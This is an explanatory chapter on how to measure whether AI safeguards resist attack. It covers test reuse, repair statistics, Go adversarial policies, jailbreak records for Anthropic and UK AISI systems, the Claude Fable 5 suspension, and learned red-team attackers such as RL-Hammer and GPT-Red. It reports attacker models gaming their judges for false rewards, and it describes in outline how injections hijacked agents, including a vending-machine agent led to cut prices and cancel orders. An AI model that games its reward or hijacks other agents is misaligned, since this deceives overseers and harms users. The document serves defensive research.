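A model can score misleadingly well on a test because it recognises the test, or because its developers fixed the failures the test found and then reused it.

Suppose the publisher's testers send the chatbot 500 random questions and get five spoilers, a failure rate of 1%. The staff fix those five failures, send all 500 questions again and get no spoilers. The rule of three would normally put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.6% after 500 questions with no failures, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes that the questions had no influence on how the staff built the system, and the staff have just rebuilt it around five of them. If the repairs did nothing for any other question, the chatbot still fails on about 1% of new ones. The second run is a useful regression test, since it shows that the repairs worked on the known failures and did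 no damage on the other 495 questions, but it doesn't provide a new measurement of the failure rate.

### How much a repair removes

Suppose the chatbot has 1,000 separate faults, each set off by one question in 100,000. Together they spoil 1% of answers. If the staff find and repair 50 faults, the failure rate will fall only to 0.95%. Repair does much more when the faults are unequal. If one large fault caused half of the failures and 500 small ones caused the rest, repairing the large one would halve the rate.

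Testers can tell these cases apart using the failures they have already found. The Good–Turing rule also estimates the failure rate that will remain after staff repair every fault the testers found. That rate is roughly the number of faults that appeared exactly once, divided by the number of random probes.

With the 1,000 small faults, it would take about 5,130 random questions to find 50 of them. On average, 48.7 faults would turn up exactly once, so the estimated failure rate after repair would be 48.7/5,130, or 0.95%. If the five spoilers in the publisher's 500 questions came from five different faults, the estimated rate after repair is still 1%. If all five came from a single fault, the estimate is zero, but five failures are too few to make that estimate reliable.

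The rule works only if the probes are random and each repair removes a whole fault without adding another. Blocking the word "proofreader" repaired only one wording of a fault. A repair in one area may also leave other areas unchanged. Timm and colleagues counted ten expert-built universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

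### Choosing the best of 100 repairs

Repeated testing can mislead even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose the staff try 100 different repairs and score each on the same 1,000 attacks. All 100 are equally good, with a true failure rate of 5%. The standard error of each score is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) = 0.69 percentage points.

If the errors are independent, the lowest of 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard errors below the true rate on average, or about 3.3%. If the chatbot failed 5% of the time before any repair, the staff would report that they had removed a third of its failures when they had removed none. With ten repairs instead of 100, the lowest score would average 3.9%. With 100 repairs and 10,000 attacks instead of 1,000, it would average about 4.5%.

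In practice, many of the repaired versions will fail on the same attacks, so their errors are partly shared and the bias is smaller. If they all failed on exactly the same attacks, they would all get the same score, and choosing the lowest would add no bias.

The simplest remedy is to score the winning repair once on new attacks, where it will average 5%. But good attacks take a lot of work to collect, and once the staff use the results to choose their next repair, they need new attacks to score it.

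*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to consult the same held-out data many times. The publisher would need a working list of attacks, which the staff may read and train on, and a sealed list drawn at random from the same source. For each new version of the chatbot, a program compares the failure rates on the two lists. If they are close, the program gives the staff only the rate on the working list, so they learn almost nothing about the sealed one. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the staff have probably fitted the chatbot to the working list, and the program gives them the sealed rate with a little random noise added. It also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops answering after it has given the sealed rate a set number of times. The noise prevents any single sealed attack from having much effect on what the staff see.

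Dwork and colleagues tested a reusable held-out set on data with random labels, where no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. When an analyst repeatedly used an ordinary held-out set to choose variables, the resulting classifier appeared to be 63% accurate on that set. With the reusable set, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

The remedy only partly solves the problem for red teams. The threshold in that experiment was about four percentage points, too coarse to catch the difference between 3.3% and 5%, and a finer threshold needs a larger sealed list. Staff usually work out what to repair by reading the attacks that succeeded, but they can't read the sealed ones. The estimate also still applies only to attacks from the same source as the sealed list.

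Reusing a test may do less harm in practice than in theory. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 100 contests on the website Kaggle, where entrants submit many attempts against the same held-out data, and found little sign of substantial overfitting. But those entrants saw only their scores, and a developer who trains a model on the attacks that beat it has far more opportunity to fit the test.

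### Progress or tired testers

If the publisher's testers find 40 failures in their first 100 hours and 10 in their last 100, the repairs may have worked, but the testers may also have run out of ideas or lost interest after finding the easiest failures.

Software engineers sometimes separate these explanations by planting faults. The publisher could secretly plant ten before the first 100 hours and ten different ones before the last 100. If the testers find eight of the ten both times, they are still finding about 80% of the faults, so the estimated number of natural faults has fallen from 50 (40/0.8) to between 12 and 13 (10/0.8), which is real progress. If they find eight of the first ten but only two of the second, the estimate is 50 both times (40/0.8 and 10/0.2), and they found fewer natural faults only because they were finding a smaller share of them. The method assumes that planted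 faults are as easy to find as natural ones, a weakness it shares with positive controls.

A cheaper check is to give the testers both the old and new versions without telling them which is which. If they still break the old version as quickly as before but can't break the new one, fatigue doesn't explain their failure. The testers may still all share a blind spot, so the publisher also needs some new testers.

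### A Go program that nobody has managed to repair

The board game Go provides an unusually clear record of attack and repair because the rules determine who has won, without a judge. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacking program against KataGo, a freely available program that plays far better than any person. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

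The attacking program won by trapping KataGo's stones rather than by playing Go well. It led KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. The same attack worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to win with it without a computer's help. Versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack still had the underlying weakness.

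Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. First, they trained KataGo on hand-built positions that contained the trap. Second, they alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to beat them. Third, they changed the design of the neural network, in case the weakness came from how the old design processed the board. Some of these repairs stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the ring trap.

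A developer who had tested the repaired programs only on the old attacks could have reported success. KataGo had learned to avoid only particular forms of the trap, much as the publisher's filter had learned only one job title.

The result is discouraging for chatbots because Go should be an easy case for a defender, since the game is narrow and KataGo's ordinary play is so strong. But the attackers could play unlimited games against a copy of KataGo that never changed or blocked them. A company can add a separate filter to its chatbot and close the account of someone who sends thousands of attacks. The Go studies are therefore good evidence about attackers with unlimited practice, but weaker evidence about attackers who get only a few attempts.

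### Anthropic's classifiers over three rounds

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version that 183 people attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, with up to $15,000 on offer. They had to find one jailbreak that would extract detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody did.

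That version also refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic changed it. With the revised filters, the model refused a share of real users' requests that was only 0.38 percentage points higher than without them. In February 2025 the company invited the public to attack a version of the new system, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

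The first clean result came from a system that Anthropic never deployed, but the two rounds don't establish that the changes made the filters weaker. The results are compatible with filters that were equally strong throughout. If each participant had an independent 1 in 339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 would find none 58% of the time.

UK AISI has since developed a fully automated attack that beats these classifiers, and also the filter that screens inputs to OpenAI's GPT-5.

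Anthropic introduced a successor in January 2026. According to Anthropic, a detector that needs little computation reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a more powerful classifier. That classifier examines both sides of the conversation, because a reply that looks innocent alone may be harmful as an answer to a particular question. Red teamers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic says the system had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach it has tested.

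The lack of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence for this claim. At the public challenge's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, attackers would find none in 1,700 hours about 63% of the time. The low rate of lesser breaks is better evidence of improvement, if the red teamers were as skilled and motivated as those who attacked the earlier system.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

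UK AISI has kept the longest public record of how hard successive systems are to break. In its report covering systems released up to October 2025, it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards. An expert took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system, but more than seven hours in another released six months later, about 40 times as long.

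This compares one search on each system, and search times vary widely. If both systems were equally hard to break, and a break was equally likely in every minute of searching, the chance that the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first would be 1/(1 + 42), or about 2.3%. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the true ratio could be far from 40. UK AISI may also have picked this pair because it showed a large change.

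The two times also measure different work. The expert used an already public attack on the first system, while the team had to invent one for the second. The ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering the public attack, but they are still a fair estimate of the time needed by a real attacker, who could have used the same attack.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies calls time a rough measure and reports that his team at UK AISI has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. If the attackers had improved by the second test, the 40-fold increase understates how much the safeguards had improved.

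The improvement was also uneven. One model Davies describes took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different developers, the time needed ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. More capable models were not much harder to break. In a public contest, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. UK AISI attributes most of the progress to the effort companies put into their defences. A developer therefore can't assume that a new, more capable model will be as hard to break as an older one, let alone harder.

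The same testers need access to each new system to extend such a record. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported in September 2026 that the institute had not received Anthropic's newest model before release.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private groups spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. Anthropic reported at the launch that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. One outside partner sent the model harmful cyber requests, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and it complied with none. But UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first test, and Anthropic thought that preventing all such jailbreaks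 was probably impossible. The company claimed that any remaining jailbreak would be slow and costly enough that it could detect attackers before they could use the jailbreak on a large scale.

The researchers at Amazon had only gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it cut off every user. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

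Anthropic disputed the severity of the finding. It tried the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. However, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* points out that Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block this type of use.

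These positions are compatible because they depend on different definitions of failure. Anthropic had set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. A user who gets one of those requests past the filters may gain nothing dangerous. Amazon's researchers found a failure if the term covers any reply that the filters should have blocked, but Anthropic's comparison suggests that they did not if it covers only help that an attacker could not easily get elsewhere.

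That comparison covers only the outputs in Amazon's report, though. Weaker models could produce those outputs, but that doesn't show how much the same technique would have obtained from Fable 5 on a harder target. To find out, testers would have to use the technique on tasks that only a model of Fable 5's ability can do.

After users regained access to the model, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, with five levels from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when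 no other tool could, would have been severe, but one that let a model find it today would score 0 because every scanner already detects it.

If Anthropic's account of what Amazon found is accurate, that jailbreak would presumably also score 0. Anthropic was a party to the dispute, so the scale will be more credible if others adopt it. Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. If developers and governments agreed on such a scale before a release, they could also agree on which findings would justify withdrawing a model.

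While the model was suspended, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department lifted the controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), and users began to regain access on July 1. According to Anthropic, CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure, like the publisher's second run of 500 questions, shows that a repair works on a known attack. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak that July is better evidence about other attacks, although FAR.AI used only fixed attacks.

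The episode was consistent with the main result of the tests before release, that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but it showed how little that result implies about narrower ones. It also showed how quickly outside effort can exceed what testers manage in advance. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access. If one in every 100,000 of 100 million users spent ten hours attacking the model, they would spend 10,000 hours in total. A developer can use tests before release to estimate how much effort a break will take, but it also needs a way to detect and repair breaks afterwards. Anthropic had planned for this by keeping all traffic to the model for 30 days so that it could investigate new attacks.

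Whether the government was right to intervene depends partly on how strongly a narrow jailbreak suggests that a model is unsafe. Anthropic argued that recalling models for such findings would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. Its objection has merit if outsiders can find a narrow jailbreak in almost any model, safe or unsafe, because finding one in Fable 5 then barely changes the odds that it is unsafe. The useful evidence was how far the jailbreak went, which officials needed some time to determine. A regulator who considers an unsafe release much worse than a needless delay could reasonably order a short pause in the meantime. The government did not explain its concern in its letter, so outsiders can't tell whether it reasoned this way.

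According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company changed Fable 5 again on August 7, adjusting the filters to hand about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model. FAR.AI had finished its tests in July, so its biology result applies to the earlier, stricter filters. Someone would have to repeat the search to learn whether the new filters resist attack equally well.

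## Attackers that are trained models

The public can spend far more hours attacking a model than its developer's staff can, so developers increasingly train other models to attack it. A learned attacker is a model trained, usually through reinforcement learning, to write attacks that succeed. In each round of training, the attacker receives a goal and writes several attacks, the defending model answers them, a judge scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the attacker to write more attacks like the ones that scored well.

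### How the training works

Suppose the publisher trains such an attacker. It writes twelve messages meant to make the chatbot reveal one novel's murderer, and the judge gives each message a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. A common training method, GRPO, compares each reward r with the other rewards for the same goal:

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes messages with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If three of the twelve work, each success gets an A of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one works, it gets 3.32, so a rare success has a large effect. If none works, all the rewards are the same and the attacker learns nothing.

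This last case makes it hard to train an attacker against a robust defender. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced RL-Hammer, which gets around this by training the attacker against an easy model and a robust one at the same time, with partial reward for beating either one. The attacker was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose prompt injections never worked on GPT-4o before training. Training against the easy model alone left the success rate on GPT-4o at 0%, while training against both raised it to 98%.

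### From offensive replies to hijacked agents

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) established the approach that later work followed. In one version, the attacker earned a reward whenever a classifier rated the chatbot's reply as toxic. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues report in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024) that this kind of training leads an attacker to repeat nearly identical attacks. Asking a model for attacks without this training produces more varied attacks, but far fewer succeed.

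Beutel and colleagues therefore split the job into two steps. A language model first wrote many goals, each with its own yes-or-no test, such as whether the reply urges the user to take daily exercise. The attacker then made several attempts at each goal, earning a reward for succeeding and for using a different style from its earlier attempts. Because each goal had its own test, they could also train the attacker on indirect prompt injection, where an attacker might want almost anything and no single classifier could recognise every success.

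Later work has mostly focused on agents. *PISmith* (2026) points out that a search attack starts afresh on each case, whereas a trained attacker learns an approach it can reuse. The attacker in *Learning to Inject* (2026) has only 1.5 billion parameters and gets a reward only after it has written a complete injection and the researchers have tried it on an agent. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model on one set of goals and found that it also got better at goals it had not been trained on (*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, 2026).

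### GPT-Red

OpenAI has trained the largest learned attacker described so far. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained the attacker against a varied group of defenders, mostly on prompt injection. The training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

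In each exercise, GPT-Red can change one tool result, such as an email or web page that an agent reads, or a few unimportant files, but not privileged ones. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it is replacing, and it can try a limited number of attacks on the defender. After a trial, it sometimes sees everything the defender did, and often the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. Few real attackers would see that much, so GPT-Red's success rate may overstate the danger from outsiders.

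Trials help because each attack can build on the reply to the last one. Wallace and colleagues tested another attacking model with the same number of queries, made either independently or in sequence. The model succeeded more often in sequence, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. To see why, suppose the publisher's chatbot refuses to name the murderer but answers yes-or-no questions about the suspects. With 16 suspects, an attacker who guesses one name at a time may need 15 questions, while one who halves the list each time needs four. GPT-Red used a search of this kind to find a secret PIN.

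OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, which were unlike those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). Part of this lead comes from being able to test attacks on the target. GPT-5.5, with no special training, did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the target. GPT-5.1 was also older than the model GPT-Red started from.

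Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, people as a group did better than an automated search, which gives this some support.

Training gave GPT-Red an advantage over GPT-5.5 on harder tasks. On ten data-theft tasks, both models made similar progress at first, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making progress. GPT-Red also successfully attacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

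### Rewards for attacks that did not work

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning learns to raise the judge's score, and it can sometimes do so without finding a real failure. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the defender had instructions never to use emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which would make the grading program report a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this.

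False successes become a bigger problem as the defender improves. Suppose a judge recognises every real success but also credits 1% of the attacks that fail. If a share r of attacks really succeed, the share of rewards that are false is

0.01(1 − r) / [r + 0.01(1 − r)].

Suppose a judge recognizes every successful attack but also marks 1% of failed attacks as successes. About 1% of the successes it records are then false when half of all attacks succeed, but 91% are false when one in 1,000 does. If the judge's errors are random, they mainly slow the attacker's training. But if a certain kind of attack reliably fools the judge, the attacker can learn to produce that kind, and its measured success rate will rise even though it gets no better at breaking the defender.

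In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia looked for false successes in their own training. In their task, the attacker must get a given piece of personal data past a detector. An attacker could seem to succeed by leaving the data out, so their program gives no reward unless the data is included.

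Their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, also credited some attacks that had achieved something other than their goal. Liu and colleagues picked out 274 credited successes in which the judge's own explanation hinted at this error. One of the researchers reviewed them all and found that none had achieved its goal. Because the team chose these cases for looking suspicious, they do not show how often the judge was wrong overall. A second model rejected 223 of the 274. In a larger set, it also rejected about a third of the successes that Opus had credited, but nobody checked how many of those rejected successes were real.

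As Liu and colleagues point out, a judge's mistake does not prove that the attacker learned to exploit it. To show that, researchers have to see the mistakes become more common during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tracks this increase in models that answer problems with known solutions and whose only reward is a judge's verdict. It dates the start of exploitation to when the rate of a particular kind of wrong but accepted answer is at least five percentage points above its starting level and stays there at the next check.

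To test the method, the researchers built a judge that accepted any answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. In one run, the model began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. In another, the model produced only five such answers in 76,800 tries and never learned to exploit the flaw. One training run without exploitation therefore doesn't show that a judge is sound, because the model may not have come across the flaw often enough to learn from it.

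Developers can block some false successes in advance. Wallace and colleagues gave no reward for attacks that broke the threat model, and rejected jailbreaks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked for something like a translation of it. But extra rules can create new shortcuts. When Wen and colleagues added a small reward for putting an attack in the right format, the attacker concentrated on the format and its success rate stayed low.

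To get a final result, testers also need a judge that the attacker has not trained against. Padmakumar and colleagues rewarded their attacker with one kind of judge and then used separate detection programs to score its attacks on unfamiliar goals. The detectors may also make mistakes, but the attacker had no chance to learn what those mistakes were.

### One trick in many wordings

Learned attackers tend to settle on a few methods because repeating what already works is an easy way to earn a reward. RL-Hammer usually ended up with a single pattern for all its goals. In one run, it put the same polite sentences before and after every instruction, and Wen and colleagues note that an attacker could use this template without the model. Runs with different random seeds settled on different patterns.

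Rewarding the attacker for variety didn't solve the problem. Without such a reward, a language model rated the similarity of its attacks at 0.96. When the researchers rewarded the attacker for producing texts with different embeddings, this rating fell to 0.01, even though it wasn't used in training. But when they read the attacks, they found the same injection each time behind a different irrelevant question. Changing the question was enough to make the attacks score as varied on both the embedding measure and the language model's rating.

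Damianakis and Psounis report that Google DeepMind rewards its red-teaming system for new manipulation techniques instead of new wordings. Rewarding new techniques is better, but it requires a judge that can tell a new technique from a new wording.

OpenAI found that the choice of defenders also matters. In early experiments with only one defender, attackers often converged on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues then trained an early GPT-Red against nine defenders and tried the attacks that succeeded against each one on the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had apparently learned to look for weaknesses specific to each defender. The result doesn't show how many methods it had for any one defender, since many attacks could also have failed to transfer if it had learned only one method for each. The researchers say only that they saw strong diversity when they inspected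 the attacks.

An attacker that sends 100,000 versions of one pattern may therefore provide little more evidence than a single probe. Training new attackers from scratch provides more. If one training run in ten would find a pattern that beats the chatbot, the publisher would need 29 independent runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### When the attacker changes too

Suppose the publisher's first attacker succeeded in 40% of its attempts on the first chatbot, and a year later a new attacker succeeds in 10% of its attempts on a new chatbot. The chatbot may have become stronger, or the attacker may have become weaker. The publisher can find out by testing both attackers on both chatbots. These figures show what it might see:

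| Attacker and chatbot | If the chatbot improved | If the attacker got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacker, old chatbot | 40% | 40% |
| New attacker, new chatbot | 10% | 10% |
| Old attacker, new chatbot | 5% | 40% |
| New attacker, old chatbot | 60% | 10% |

Wallace and colleagues ran this kind of test on versions of the attacker and defender saved at different points in training. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it did well mainly against the defender used in its training.

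The results for RL-Hammer show how misleading a single attacker can be. Wen and colleagues trained separate attackers against different models, each with an easy model alongside, and tried them on 100 cases per target. Part of their results follows:

| Attacker trained against | Success on Meta-SecAlign-70B | On GPT-4o | On GPT-5 | On Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 99% | 11% | 0% | 36% |
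| GPT-4o | 70% | 98% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 63% | 72% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 2% | 0% | 83% |

Attackers trained against GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded against those models 72% and 83% of the time, respectively. A tester who had only the attacker trained against GPT-4o would wrongly conclude that both models were almost unbreakable. The highest figure in each column is the best guide to how weak a target is, though an attacker nobody has trained yet might do better.

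### When the target is more capable than the attacker

An attacker's failure is stronger evidence that a model is safe when the attacker would probably have broken an unsafe one. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied how an attack's success depends on the abilities of the attacker and the target. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that they would not refuse to attack. They gave these attackers instructions for four known jailbreak methods but did not train any of them to attack. They then tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each request.

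They measured ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, the capability gap is

δ = ln[a / (1 − a)] − ln[t / (1 − t)].

For a typical target, the share s of requests on which the attack succeeds then follows

ln[s / (1 − s)] = 1.73δ − 0.79.

On this curve, an attacker succeeds on 31% of requests when the target is equally capable. The best attackers in the study scored about 62%, which gives them a predicted success rate of 9% against a target that scores 80%. If someone later released an attacker that scored 90%, its predicted success rate against the same target would be 65%. A good test result can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the target, so Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model appears.

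They also use the curve to forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. This forecast is more doubtful because it treats a person as an attacker with a multiple-choice score of 89.8%, which is a crude measure of someone's skill at manipulation. People can also reuse a successful trick on other requests, which the four methods in the study did not do.

Defensive ability doesn't always follow general ability either. Four early Llama models resisted attack far better than their scores predicted, perhaps because they had heavier safety training. In the public contest that UK AISI described, capability explained little of the variation in robustness. The contest may have covered a narrower range of models than the study, which included some with only about a billion parameters.

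The more serious limitation is that training can turn a weak model into a strong attacker. RL-Hammer started from a model far less capable than GPT-5 and still hijacked GPT-5 in 72% of cases. Its jailbreaks, the kind of attack in the capability study, succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-4o and 97% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Panfilov and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that trained attackers often transfer poorly to newer targets. The RL-Hammer table supports this, but a real attacker can train against the newer target directly. The curve is therefore better evidence about attackers who rely on instructions alone.

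A target might still become so capable that even the best trained attacker rarely succeeds, and a clean result would then mostly show that the attackers were weak. Suppose that attacker breaks 7% of unsafe models and 1% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then provides only 0.09 bits of evidence that a model is acceptable, compared with 3.17 bits from the strong red team in the earlier example. Matching that would take about 35 independent failures, and repeated campaigns by one learned attacker are unlikely to be independent.

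If the attacker is less capable than the target, testers could give it advantages that outsiders lack, such as more queries or access to the target's word probabilities. They could also train a copy of the target to attack it, which would remove the gap in general ability. In either case, they would need to try the attacker on a system that is as capable as the target and known to be breakable before treating its failures as evidence that the target is robust.

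### Attackers and defenders from one family

An attacker copied from the target may also share its blind spots. Suppose the publisher builds its chatbot and its attacker from a model trained on little Welsh. The chatbot never learned to keep secrets in Welsh, and the attacker rarely writes in it, so the test misses the weakness.

The judge can have the same blind spot. In some of the training runs by Padmakumar and colleagues, Qwen3-8B was the target, the judge and the starting point for the attacker. If the model fails to detect a problem in a reply when writing it, it may also miss the problem when scoring it. The researchers used other judges for their final tests, which reduces this risk.

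Adding more attackers from the same family helps only up to a point. Suppose a share b of the defender's flaws lies in a blind spot that the whole family shares, and each attacker independently misses a share m of the rest. The share that all n attackers miss is

b + (1 − b)mⁿ.

If b is 10% and m is 20%, one attacker misses 28% of the flaws and five together miss just over 10%. Adding more attackers from that family will never find the remaining 10%. Adding one attacker from another family, which independently misses 28%, would reduce the share missed to about 2.8%.

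None of these studies measured b, and using a related model can also help an attacker. GPT-Red learned to write injections that imitate the defender's private reasoning, which the defender then treated as its own. An RL-Hammer attacker trained against the smaller version of Meta-SecAlign succeeded 99% of the time against the larger one, so the two versions share weaknesses. But the RL-Hammer attackers, which all started from a Llama model, also broke models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic after training against them. It therefore seems sensible to use attackers from both inside and outside the defender's model family.

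A developer could check its attacker model for blind spots by testing whether it finds flaws that other testers have already found. Suppose people and unrelated models have found 50 flaws in the publisher's chatbot, and the publisher's own attacker finds 35 of them without help. Reading the 15 it missed, or 30%, may show whether they have something in common, such as a language. The check can't reveal flaws that nobody has found. OpenAI restricts GPT-Red to internal use to keep it from malicious users, so outsiders can't run this check on it unless the company gives them access.

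## Training attacker and defender against each other

OpenAI built GPT-Red to test its other models and to make them harder to attack. It used self-play, in which an attacker and one or more defenders are trained against each other. When an attack works, the defenders learn to resist it, and the attacker has to find a different one.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Suppose the publisher trains its chatbot this way. Let s(D, A) be the chance that attacker A gets a spoiler from defender D. The attacker tries to raise this chance, and the defender tries to keep it low even against whichever attacker does best. The defender's aim is therefore

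min over D of max over A of s(D, A).

The two sides are at a Nash equilibrium when neither can do better by changing alone. If D* and A* are the defender and attacker at that point, A* has no room to improve, so

s(D*, A) ≤ s(D*, A*), for every attacker A that the game allows.

If A* gets a spoiler 2% of the time, no other attacker in the game gets one more often. This is budget-limited robustness with δ = 2%, provided the game allows every attacker within budget B.

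An equilibrium need not be safe. If no defender can hold its best attacker below 30%, then 30% is where the game settles.

The guarantee also covers only the attacks that the game allows. GPT-Red may alter one tool result or a few unimportant files, so even a perfect equilibrium would not show how the defender responds when an attacker plants half an instruction in each of two emails. The guarantee is further limited to attackers that the training can produce. If an attacker stops improving, that shows only that this training procedure found nothing better. The natural check is to freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it from scratch. Researchers did this with the Go program KataGo after many rounds of training it against new attackers, and the next attacker still won.

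In *Chasing moving targets with online self-play reinforcement learning for safer language models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) have one language model play both attacker and defender, and prove that at an equilibrium the defender responds safely to any prompt. If some prompt still drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could do better by switching to it, so the two would not be at an equilibrium. The proof assumes that the attacker can send any prompt and that the judge rating the replies makes no mistakes. Neither is true of a real training run, which may also never reach an equilibrium.

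A chatbot that never replied would win the publisher's game. For prompt injection, Wallace and colleagues therefore usually reward the attacker for achieving its goal and the defender for both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. The inequality above still holds, since it depends only on the attacker being unable to improve. But the defender may now accept a slightly higher risk of attack to get more work done.

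### Rock, paper, scissors

Two players can keep learning to beat each other without either getting better overall. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the defender always plays rock and the attacker always plays scissors. The attacker learns to play paper and wins every game. The defender then switches to scissors, the attacker to rock, the defender to paper, the attacker to scissors, and the defender back to rock. Each of these six changes takes a player from losing every game to winning every game, but together they return both players to their original strategies.

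Something similar could happen to a chatbot that forgets earlier training. It might learn to refuse people who lie about their jobs, then lose some of that resistance as it learns to protect secrets from people who ask in Welsh, and the same thing could happen with each new attack. Its developers would still see it beat the latest attacker after every round of training.

One remedy is to train against a population of opponents, including old ones. Against an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors, every choice wins a third of the time, so a player gains nothing by switching. If each player always picks the best reply to the opponent's whole record, each choice's share of the plays approaches a third, which is the equilibrium. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this method approaches equilibrium in every two-player game with a finite number of choices in which one side's gain is the other's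 loss.

Unlike a player of rock-paper-scissors, who has no move that beats all the others, a chatbot can learn to resist several tricks at once. Keeping old attackers in training encourages this, but only to the extent that the attackers differ. Ten attackers that all claim to be a proofreader add little to one such attacker.

Testing saved attackers against saved defenders can also show whether a run made progress or cycled. If it made progress, late attackers should beat both early and late defenders more often than early attackers do. If it cycled, some older attacker will do better than the newest one against the newest defender.

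### OpenAI's defenders during training

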